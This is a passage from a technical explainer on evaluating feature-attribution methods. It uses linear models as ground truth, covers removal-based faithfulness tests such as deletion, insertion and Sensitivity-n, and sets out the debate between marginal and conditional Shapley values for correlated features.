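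The comparison between methods is less reliable, because adding the true averages to SHAP's output raises its cosine similarity even if the attributions are wrong. In the running example, a broken version of SHAP that returned (0, 0, 0) would become (2, 6, 0) after the conversion. Its cosine similarity to (6, 3, 0) would be 0.71, a distance of 0.29, which is better than several of the scores for LIME and partial dependence. This effect doesn't explain distances as small as 0.001. Still, absolute errors would give a fairer comparison, because they don't change when the same averages are added to both vectors.

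Partial dependence may have had the opposite problem. For an additive model without interactions, it is exact once the average prediction is subtracted, as in the conversion from (13, 6, 9) to (4, −3, 0). The paper describes conversions for the other methods but none for partial dependence, so the method's large errors could be mostly constant offsets. The researchers note that some of the explained curves had the right shape but the wrong height.

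They also checked whether methods whose contributions add up to nearly the right prediction have more accurate individual contributions. The rank correlation between the accuracy of the sum and the accuracy of the individual contributions ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven rows of the table. This is further evidence that testing the sum can't replace comparing individual features.

### The same function in two networks

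The comparisons so far treat the model as a formula, but some methods also depend on how a network computes that formula. A linear model can test for this if the tester builds it from nonlinear parts. For any number x,

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The right-hand side is 2 − 0 when x is 2 and 0 − 2 when x is −2. The function is linear with a coefficient of 1, so with a zero baseline the reference value at x = −2 is −2.

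Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient for ReLU networks, fails this test. The ordinary gradient starts with a signal of 1 at the output and passes it backwards, multiplying by the weights along the way. A ReLU lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the signal itself must be positive. At x = −2, the two paths work out as follows:

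| Path | Input to the ReLU | Signal reaching the ReLU | Ordinary gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −ReLU(−x) | 2 | −1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0 |

The first ReLU blocks the signal in both methods because its input is negative. The second has a positive input, so the ordinary gradient passes through it. But the minus sign in front of the second ReLU makes the signal negative, so guided backpropagation blocks it and gives a total of 0, as if the output did not depend on x. If the network computed x directly, without any ReLU, guided backpropagation would correctly give 1.

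At x = 2, guided backpropagation gives 1 for both networks, so a tester who tried only positive inputs would miss the fault. Multiplying by the deviation doesn't correct the result at x = −2, because guided backpropagation gives 0 there and 0 × (−2) is still 0.

The ordinary gradient passes at both points but can fail at x = 0, where many programs set the slope of ReLU to 0. Both paths then give 0, so the total is 0 instead of 1. This can affect Integrated Gradients when the line from the baseline to the input crosses zero. With four steps from −2 to 2, the program evaluates the gradient at −1, 0, 1 and 2 and gets 1, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.75, so the attribution is 3 instead of 4. Only the gradient at 0 is wrong, so the error shrinks as the number of steps grows, and with 100 steps the attribution is 3.96.

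DeepLIFT passes this test. With a zero baseline and x = −2, the output of the second ReLU changes by as much as its input, so DeepLIFT propagates the full change and gives −2. But DeepLIFT can fail on other networks that compute linear functions, such as the running example combined with the earlier network that always outputs 0. With a zero baseline, the reference values are (6, 3, 0), but DeepLIFT would give (5.5, 3.5, 0). Both lists sum to 9, so only a feature-by-feature comparison reveals the error.

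Kernel SHAP and occlusion can't fail in this way, because they use only the model's outputs and so would give both networks the same attributions. For methods that work through a network's internal units, a tester should run the same linear function in several forms, with positive and negative inputs, and require every form to give the same attributions for the same input.

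## Testing faithfulness by removing features

Comparing attributions with reference values works only when the tester knows the correct attributions. For other models, researchers usually test faithfulness, meaning how well the attributions reflect what the model computes, by removing features and recording how the output changes. The tester doesn't need to know the coefficients, but has to choose a replacement value for each removed feature. With a linear model, the tester can calculate exactly how much the result depends on that choice.

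### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test scores a list of attributions as follows:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first feature with a chosen value and record the model's output.
3. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, and so on, recording the output each time.
4. Add up the recorded outputs. A lower total is better.

Removing the features that raised the prediction most should make it fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the original values in the same order, so a higher total is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) credits this pair of tests to 2018 work on image classifiers by Petsiuk and colleagues. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by painting them a plain colour but inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image, because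 the classifier might label an oval patch on a grey background as a balloon.

In the running example, the reference values (4, −3, 0) put the features in the order x₁, x₃, x₂. With the baseline (1, 2, 0) as the replacement, the output falls from 10 to 6, stays at 6 and then rises to 9, for a total of 21. The first feature removed affects all three recorded outputs, the second affects two and the third only one, so the total is

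3 × 10 − (3 × 4 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−3)) = 21

No other order gives a lower total. More generally, Hama and colleagues prove that the best order for additive models sorts the features by how much the output changes when each one moves to its replacement value.

A total of 21 is hard to interpret by itself. Hama and colleagues prefer to measure the area between the recorded outputs and a straight line from the first output to the last. By this measure, a random order scores 0 on average on an additive model. In the running example, the best order scores 7 and the worst −7.

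Both tests use only the ranking. Attributions of (400, −3, 0) would do just as well as the reference values.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues propose a stricter test that uses the numbers themselves. An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ Aᵢ (over the features in S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to the baseline)

With n = 1, this is the definition of occlusion. With n equal to the number of features, it is completeness. The reference values in the running example satisfy it for every n:

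| Features set to the baseline | Output | Fall from 10 | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ | 13 | −3 | −3 |
| x₃ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 9 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 6 | 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 13 | −3 | −3 + 0 = −3 |
| All three | 9 | 1 | 4 − 3 + 0 = 1 |

In any linear model, setting the features in a set S to their baseline values lowers the output by the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) over S. The intercept and every term outside S are the same in both outputs, so they cancel when the new output is subtracted from the original.

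No attributions can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 when the features interact, as in f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be 1. Removing both features also lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires the attributions to sum to 1, not 2.

Ancona and colleagues' proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains such a pair of features, which isn't quite right. The model x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear but has no such pair, because it is additive. At the input (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the attributions (4, 1) satisfy Sensitivity-n for n = 1 and n = 2.

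For neural networks, where interactions are common, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came to meeting the definition. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated the sums of attributions with the changes in output. Occlusion did best on very small sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were better suited to large ones. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlations for nearly every n, which suggests that the network treated the words almost independently. This test is looser than the definition, because doubling every attribution doesn't change the correlation.

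### How a correct attribution can fail

So far, the test and the attributions have used the same replacement values. Suppose the tester instead removes features by setting them to zero. Replacing x₂ with its baseline value of 2 raises the output from 10 to 13, but replacing it with 0 lowers the output to 7. The attribution of −3 is correct for the baseline, but a tester using zeros would conclude that it has the wrong sign.

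The deletion totals change as well:

| Attributions | Order of removal | Total, replacing with (1, 2, 0) | Total, replacing with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, 0), reference values | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 21 | 9 |
| (6, 3, 0), coefficient times value | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 24 | 6 |
| (2, 3, 0), coefficients | x₂, x₁, x₃ | 31 | 9 |

The reference values and coefficient times value each score best when removed features are replaced with that method's own baseline. When removed features are set to zero, the reference values do no better than the coefficients alone.

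Current benchmarks can have the same mismatch. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on image classifiers, replacing removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. One of their tests, like Ancona and colleagues', correlates sums of attributions with falls in the output. On this test, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.02 with a black baseline, but 0.21 when averaged over 16 baselines of random noise. Kavak and Wachinger blame the low score on the black baseline, which gives dark pixels almost no credit. The mismatch probably contributes too, because the attributions explain the difference from black while the test measures a change towards the average colour. It can't be the whole explanation, because a method that uses real training images as baselines, which average to about that colour, scored only 0.06.

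### Back to the Baseline

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, study how the choice of replacement affects deletion and insertion tests, beginning with linear models. As before, the gradient and SmoothGrad return wᵢ, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion return wᵢxᵢ with a zero baseline. (For Integrated Gradients, the paper prints half of wᵢxᵢ because of a slip in the integral, but halving every attribution doesn't change the ranking.)

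The paper also covers RISE, which repeatedly sets a random half of the features to zero and scores each feature by the model's average output when that feature is kept. On a linear model, RISE gives feature i the score b + ½(Σ wⱼxⱼ + wᵢxᵢ), so the scores in the running example are (8.5, 7, 5.5).

If the test replaces features with zeros, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The test adds up the outputs after each removal, and a feature removed earlier affects more of them, so the total is lowest when features are removed from largest wᵢxᵢ to smallest. This follows from the rearrangement inequality, by which a sum of products is largest when both lists of numbers are in the same order. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the features this way, so all four get the best possible score, for insertion as well as removal.

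RISE gets a perfect score on this test even though its attributions are wrong. In the running example, they sum to 21, when the correct sum for a zero baseline is 9. RISE also attributes 5.5 to x₃, which has a coefficient of zero.

Picard and colleagues then consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. The noise averages ½, so removing feature i changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value, and the best order depends only on the coefficients. They conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for deletion, but these methods order the features backwards. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive coefficient raises the output, so removing the smallest coefficients first gives the lowest total. In the running example, the gradient's order gives an average total of 36.5, the worst possible, and the reverse order gives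 33.5. The gradient's order would be best if the noise averaged −½, and every order would have the same expected total if it averaged zero.

The paper's experiments replace the original values with noise instead of adding noise to them. On a linear model, replacing features with this noise has the same average effect as setting them all to ½, so coefficient times deviation from ½ would score best. These corrections don't change the broader conclusion that, even on a linear model, changing the replacement can change which method scores best.

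Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image classifier, with 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods varied greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but they don't trust it either. Insertion starts from an image with no original pixels, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike the model's training data. A method may therefore score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data. On a vision transformer, another type of classifier, deletion was just as unstable and insertion was slightly unstable too. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed, didn't make the rankings stable.

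Picard and colleagues want replacement pixels that remove information without making the image too unfamiliar to the classifier. Existing replacements did better on one goal only by doing worse on the other, and the classifier made confident predictions for some images that consisted entirely of replacement pixels. Filling the gaps with a generative model can restore the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow.

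The proposed remedy is to generate one replacement image for each classifier by searching for an image that makes every input to the classifier's final layer zero while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of real images. This gave a better trade-off between the two goals than the other replacements. The new replacement may still rank attribution methods incorrectly, which is hard to check because there is no known answer for ResNet50. In a linear model, the inputs to the final layer are the features themselves, so the target would be all zeros, which can be an arbitrary choice, as it is for a temperature in degrees Celsius.

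Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, found more stable rankings. They compared three methods on one image classifier, replacing pixels with noise, zeros or a blur, and the methods ranked in the same order each time. This is limited evidence, since three methods have only six possible orders. The top-ranked method, Ra-NEM, was also their own, and they had trained it with all three replacements.

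### Does the test favour its own method?

Ra-NEM, a neural network trained to produce rankings that score well on insertion and deletion tests, had the best average score across four classifiers. Its success illustrates a general objection to removal tests, which is that they favor methods built on the same kind of removal.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show that an attribution method can score well on a test by computing or searching for what the test rewards. One common test removes each word of a text in turn and checks whether the attributions rank the words by how much the output changes. Occlusion's attributions are exactly these changes, so it always gets a perfect score of 1. LIME scored 0.53 on the same test with a classifier of film reviews. When no existing method is guaranteed the best score, a computer search can look for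 a ranking that does well. On a deletion test where higher scores are better, the search scored 0.74, while LIME, the best of the existing methods, scored 0.68.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable on tests that track the predicted probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing. This claim is too strong if features interact. Hama and colleagues give an example in which three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 on their own. Suppose the first two overlap, so that together they add 1.5 less than their sum. Inserting the features in order of their individual effects gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, a total of 11. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, a total of 11.5. The Shapley values, 2.25, 1.25 and 1, also give the lower-scoring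 order, even though they are correct and use the same replacement as the test.

Rawal and colleagues would avoid removal tests altogether because of the shared assumptions, and they tried to show the harm in practice. They used 10 models that base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but that an attacker has altered so that LIME or SHAP reports a harmless feature instead. The attack works because these methods run the model on artificial inputs. A good test should score an explanation that names the protected attribute above one that names the harmless feature. A test that altered the most important feature failed to do this for 3 of the models, and one that altered the unimportant features failed for 7. Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, which uses only real data, succeeded for all 10.

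The best reply to the objection is that stating the replacement value makes the question about the model precise. "How important is x₂?" has several reasonable answers, but "How much would the output change if x₂ were 2?" has only one. If an attribution method and a test both use 2, they measure the same change, and a test that used 0 would measure a different one. Hama and colleagues describe an image that an attacker has altered in a few pixels to change its classification. Deleting towards the altered image shows that the classification depends on few pixels, while inserting into a blurred image may show that it depends on many. They regard both results as correct because the two tests "address different issues".

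Zhou and Shah's search also did well on some tests it hadn't optimised for, so optimising for a test doesn't necessarily mean gaming it. On average, changing the classifier's decision required removing 25% of the words when following the search's rankings, compared with 28% when following LIME's.

The reply works best for linear models, because they apply the same formula to the artificial inputs used in testing as to real ones. Even for these models, a good score shows only that a method answers the stated question, which may not be worth asking. Zhou and Shah therefore recommend measuring whether explanations help people with practical tasks, such as noticing that a model relies on a spurious clue.

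A tester can also use a linear model to check the removal test itself. If the tester calculates the reference values with the test's replacement, no other attributions should get a better score. If some do, either the test has a bug or the tester is wrong about which replacement it uses.

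## Correlated features: two ways to remove a feature

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed features, and Shapley attributions depend on what replaces the absent ones. So far, the values for absent features have come from a baseline or from background data, regardless of the known features' values. When features are correlated, a method can instead use the known features to predict the absent ones and fill in the predicted values.

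The two approaches give different attributions even for a linear model, and researchers disagree about which attributions are right.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

The two approaches correspond to two definitions of the value function v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The known features keep their actual values, and the method averages over the other features' values in the whole dataset.
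- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The method averages only over cases that share the known values.

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a person is two metres tall. The marginal version averages over everyone's weight, including those of very short people. The conditional version averages over the weights of people who are two metres tall. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

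Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so their software treated features as independent and computed the marginal version as an approximation. Some researchers then tried to improve the approximation, while others argued that the marginal version was the right method.

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, SHAP's method for tree models, default to the marginal version, and the R package shapr offers many ways to estimate the conditional one.

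### The formulas for a linear model

On a linear model, revealing a feature in the marginal version changes only that feature's own term. The attribution is therefore the reference value with the feature's average, μᵢ, as the baseline:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

whatever the correlation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes a further variant that draws the absent features independently of each other as well. It gives the same attributions on a linear model, where only the averages matter, and analysts in that study rated it the clearest.

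In the conditional version, revealing one feature also changes the best guess about the others. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and deviate from their averages by d₂ and d₃. Someone who knows only x₂ should expect x₃ to deviate by ρd₂, and someone who knows only x₃ should expect x₂ to deviate by ρd₃. The effect of revealing each feature therefore depends on the order:

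| Order | Effect of revealing x₂ | Effect of revealing x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, then x₃ | w₂d₂ + ρw₃d₂ | w₃d₃ − ρw₃d₂ |
| x₃, then x₂ | w₂d₂ − ρw₂d₃ | w₃d₃ + ρw₂d₃ |

Averaging the two orders gives

φ₂ = w₂d₂ + ½ρ(w₃d₂ − w₂d₃)

φ₃ = w₃d₃ − ½ρ(w₃d₂ − w₂d₃)

Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same result for features with a mean of zero. Correlation moves attribution from one feature to the other without changing the total. The amount moved is zero if ρ = 0, or if w₃d₂ = w₂d₃ for that input. Sarpong and Commey therefore slightly overstate the difference when they write that the two versions always give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

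In the running example, take the average of the data, (1, 2, 0), as the baseline. Let x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5, and let x₁ be independent of both. The average output is 9. Learning that x₃ is 2 raises the expected value of x₂ from 2 to 3 and the expected output from 9 to 12. Learning that x₂ is 1 then lowers the expected output to 6. In the other order, learning x₂ lowers the expected output from 9 to 6, and learning x₃ doesn't change it.

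| Version | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 4 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The conditional version assigns 1.5 to x₃, although the model never uses it, because a high x₃ suggests a high x₂. It also gives x₂ a more negative attribution, because x₂ is further below the value expected given x₃. If the correlation were −0.5, both features would get −1.5. The unused feature would then appear to lower the prediction, even though the model and the input were the same.

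*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) points out that when features are independent, a feature's attribution depends only on its own deviation from its average. With correlation, the conditional attribution also depends on the other features' values. Take the model x_A + x_B with a correlation of 0.5, and an input where A is 2 above its average and B is exactly average. The marginal attributions are (2, 0) and the conditional ones are (2.5, −0.5). B's conditional attribution is negative because A's high value makes us expect B to be above average too, but B is only average. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) derives formulas for a linear model with three variables, in which each conditional attribution also involves the values of the other variables.

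A tester who compares a conditional method with wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) will find errors of 1.5 in the running example even if the method works perfectly. The reference for such a method has to come from the conditional formula. Simulated data are safest for this test because the tester knows the correlation exactly.

### Two dummy axioms

Shapley values satisfy a dummy axiom, so it seems impossible for x₃ to get 1.5. The explanation is that two axioms share the name:

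- The dummy axiom for the model gives zero to a feature if the model's function does not depend on it.
- The dummy axiom for the game gives zero to a feature if adding it to a set of known features never changes v(S).

Shapley values always satisfy the dummy axiom for the game defined by the value function v(S), with the features as players. In the running example, the conditional v(S) is 9 when nothing is known and 12 when only x₃ is known, so x₃ is not a dummy in the conditional game, even though it is a dummy in the model. In the marginal game, adding x₃ never changes v(S), so the game and model versions of the axiom both require x₃ to have an attribution of zero.

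*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains the apparent paradox with an even simpler model, f = x₁. The two features always match, and they are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, while the marginal version gives x₁ the full 0.5.

The classic proof that the Shapley value is unique uses the axiom for the game, so it supports the marginal and conditional versions equally. But the earlier derivation of the reference values for linear models used the axiom for the model, which the conditional version violates.

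Sundararajan and Najmi state the dummy axiom for the model, and they say that conditional attributions also break linearity. The claim about linearity depends on how they set up their example, which adds the models y² and x. They explain y² using only y, and x using only x, but they include both features when they explain the sum. At the input they choose, y² is 22.5 above its average and x is 4 above. If both features are included throughout, the conditional version splits each amount equally, so y gets 11.25 from one model and 2 from the other. For the sum of the models it gets 13.25, as linearity requires. With a fixed list of features, conditional attributions therefore satisfy two of the three axioms, completeness and linearity, and break only the dummy axiom for the model.

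### The case for marginal attributions

Janzing and colleagues argue from causality. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number someone enters into the program. Height and weight are linked in the world, but anyone can enter a different height without changing the weight. To find an input's effect on the output, one should set that input and let the others vary as they usually do. Using the entered height to guess the weight would mix in the effect of weight. The argument concerns only the program, so it needs no assumptions about how height and weight affect each other in people.

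Their experiments add less than this argument does. They ran both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and measured how far each version's attributions were from wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). The marginal version was more accurate, but that was almost guaranteed, because wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is the marginal formula and the two could differ only through sampling error. Janzing and colleagues justify comparing against this formula by noting that its terms add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but the conditional attributions have the same sum, so this property doesn't favor either version.

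Sundararajan and Najmi give more troubling examples. In one, their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of the ten available features, yet the conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

A feature's conditional attribution can fall when an increase in that feature raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y and three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. But the conditional attribution of y falls from 16.1 to −7.9, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which adds 100 to the output. The marginal attribution of y rises by 1, from −0.67 to 0.33, which matches y's coefficient.

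Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. The simplest way is to average over cases in the data that match the known values, but as Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey, hardly anyone is exactly 5.879 feet tall. In the extreme case, where each of the input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, any one feature identifies the case and its output. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same attribution. In the running example, each would get 1/3, including x₃. Including near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be. Assuming the data are normally distributed gives exact formulas, but these may be wrong for the real data.

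### The case for conditional attributions

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that assuming independent features can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to correlated features and report that their extension comes closer to the true Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones. Two of the values in (4, −3, 0) are off by 1.5 under their definition, as are two of the values in (4, −4.5, 1.5) under Janzing and colleagues' definition. Neither side's accuracy figures can settle the dispute, because each side measures accuracy against its own definition.

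A better argument for conditional attributions is that they can reveal indirect reliance on a feature. If a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnicity, and the two are correlated, the marginal version gives ethnicity exactly zero, while the conditional version generally gives it some credit. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues consider this useful for detecting whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features. The credit shows that ethnicity carries information about the score. An auditor may also need to know whether the lender would score two applicants differently if they differed only in ethnicity, which the credit doesn't show.

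The other main argument against the marginal version is that it can run the model on people who couldn't exist, because it combines the known values with values from unrelated cases. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), by Frye and colleagues, defends attributions that depend only on how the model behaves on the data manifold, the region where real cases lie. To avoid unrealistic inputs, Frye and colleagues train a second model to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs.

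Aas and colleagues also suggest summing the attributions of dependent features and reporting only the group's total. On a linear model, this can remove the disagreement. In the running example, x₂ and x₃ together get −3 in both versions. The totals always agree if the group is independent of the remaining features, because correlation then shifts attribution only between features within the group. However, the reader can no longer tell which feature in the group the model used.

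### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use linear models to argue that neither version is right in general. They call marginal attributions "true to the model" because they describe the function the model computes, and conditional attributions "true to the data" because they also reflect how features vary together.

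Their simulation uses f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with normally distributed features that have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and explains the input (1, 1, 1). The marginal attributions are always (1, 2, 3). The exact conditional attributions for the correlations they tried are:

| Correlation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.99 between x₂ and x₃ only | 1 | 2.495 | 2.505 |
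| 0.1 between every pair | 1.14 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 between every pair | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the three features get almost equal credit, although one coefficient is three times another. Sampled estimates also converged more slowly when correlation was high. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the features, which quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Chen and colleagues confine this work to two matrices that they compute once per dataset, after which explaining a case takes only a few multiplications.

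Chen and colleagues then fitted a linear model to health survey data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal version gave BMI zero credit. The conditional version gave BMI noticeable credit and the other features less, because BMI is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the conditional version could help detect bias, though they concede that a simple check of correlations could also find features that stand in for an excluded one.

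Two further experiments were meant to show when each version is preferable. One used a logistic regression that predicts default, with data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, the features were ranked by attribution, and up to ten of them were set to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

This result was guaranteed because the log-odds are linear and the test, like the marginal version, replaces features with their averages. No other ranking can do better in such a test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this connection. Their case for using marginal attributions here is sound even without the experiment, because an applicant who wants a different decision gains nothing by changing a feature that the bank's formula ignores.

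Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, show that the best ranking of features depends on what replaces a removed feature's value. They imagine a mayor who wants to raise house prices, and use a linear model of prices in Boston to explain 200 randomly chosen towns. When they replaced features with their overall averages, following the marginal ranking raised the predicted price most. They then set each feature to the value predicted from the unchanged features, reasoning that a town's crime rate, for example, can realistically change only so much while its schools stay the same. This time, the predicted price rose most when they followed the ranking from an attribution that measures each feature's distance from its predicted value. They had expected both results from the formulas.

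The conditional version did better in Chen and colleagues' other experiment. They took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the levels of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional attributions found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, at every position in the list.

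Unlike the loan test, this experiment has an answer that doesn't depend on either formula. But that answer is about the data rather than the model. If the Lasso picks the wrong gene from a correlated group, an accurate explanation of the model will point to the wrong gene. Spreading credit across the group makes it possible to find the right gene, but it also credits genes that are merely correlated with it.

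Chen and colleagues also spread the credit among correlated features by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to share coefficients among such features, and using marginal attributions. This worked about as well. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional version took six hours.

Michiels and colleagues object that "true to the data" is an incomplete description of conditional attributions, which also depend on the model. In the running example, doubling the coefficient of x₂ would double the credit for x₃ from 1.5 to 3. A conditional attribution therefore reflects both the model and the data, and a reader can't tell from the number alone how much comes from each.

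### Objections to both versions

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept the main objections to both ways of removing a feature and call the choice between them a "catch-22".

They object that the conditional version requires someone to decide which features to include. In the running example, leaving out x₃ gives (4, −3) and including it gives (4, −4.5, 1.5), although the model ignores x₃ either way. Including an exact copy of a feature also changes the attributions. For the model x_A + x_B, the conditional attributions were 2.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Adding a feature C that always equals B changes them to 2.33 for A and −0.17 each for B and C. This moves the combined attribution of B and C closer to zero, although C has no effect on any prediction. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is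 a sensitive characteristic and C a harmless feature that happens to match it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers.

They argue against the marginal version using a dataset in which one feature is the product of two others, X₃ = X₁X₂. Filling in X₃ independently of X₁ and X₂ almost always breaks this rule. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output on them may have little to do with what it learned.

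They also doubt that Shapley values suit non-additive models, even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. They accept that the formula for linear models with independent features fits common intuition, and object only to extending the method beyond such cases.

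In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues respond that having two versions is not a weakness specific to Shapley values, because any importance measure has to handle correlated features somehow. Even ordinary regression can divide coefficients among them almost arbitrarily. This response is fair, but users still have to choose between the two versions.

### Causal and mixed proposals

Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version is unsound because it treats correlation as causation. With two features, it averages the attributions from two causal assumptions. If x₃ influences x₂ in the running example, one could reveal x₃ first and give it 3, leaving −6 for x₂. If x₂ influences x₃, one could reveal x₂ first and give it −3, leaving 0 for x₃. Averaging these gives the conditional attributions, −4.5 for x₂ and 1.5 for x₃. Normally at most one of the assumptions would be true, and neither is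 if a third factor influences both features.

This is a good reason not to read conditional attributions as effects. It is a weaker objection to reading them as changes in expectation, because learning x₃ raises the expected output from 9 to 12 whatever the cause of the correlation.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes putting the causal relations into the value function. When a feature is known, the method works out how setting it in the real world would change the other features. In the running example, the attributions for x₂ and x₃ would then depend on why the two are correlated:

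| Reason for the correlation | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ influences x₂ | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ influences x₃ | −3 | 0 |
| A third factor influences both | −3 | 0 |

This seems the best answer for someone who plans to change x₃ in the world and wants to know how that will affect the prediction. But the causal relations are unknown in the vast majority of applications, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey.

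Michiels and colleagues split each conditional attribution, without causal knowledge, into a direct part, which comes from the feature's role in the model, and an indirect part, which comes from the information it gives about other features. In the running example, the −4.5 for x₂ is entirely direct, and the 1.5 for x₃ is entirely indirect. The direct part satisfies the dummy axiom for the model but differs from the marginal attribution, which is −3 for x₂. The direct parts sum to 4 − 4.5 + 0 = −0.5, which doesn't equal the change in output.

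They illustrate the split with the model f = x₁. In a court, x₁ is a criminal record and x₂ is race; in a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. If the two features match 70% of the time and both are 1, the conditional attributions are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, and the 0.1 is entirely indirect. The defendant can see that the model doesn't use race directly, and the patient can see that obesity is relevant. But the 0.1 helps the patient only if losing weight would lower the heart rate, which the correlation can't establish.

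*RelShap* (2026) covers cases where one feature determines another, as an exact age determines an age band. When the age is known, the method fills in the age band, but it doesn't infer the age from the age band. On a linear model with these two features, exactly half of the age band's marginal attribution moves to the age. Users need to know only which feature determines which, but the method credits age for the effect of a separate model input.

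*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) introduces ManifoldShap, which keeps the marginal version but discards unrealistic combinations of values. In one experiment, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. The marginal version never ranks the unused x₂ first, while the conditional version does so for more than 30% of inputs and ManifoldShap for 4%.

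They then changed the model so that it also used x₂, but only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. The test error stayed at zero. The marginal version now ranked x₂ first for more than half of the inputs, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. So ManifoldShap doesn't exactly match the reference values on a linear model, but it is more stable when a model behaves strangely on unrealistic inputs.

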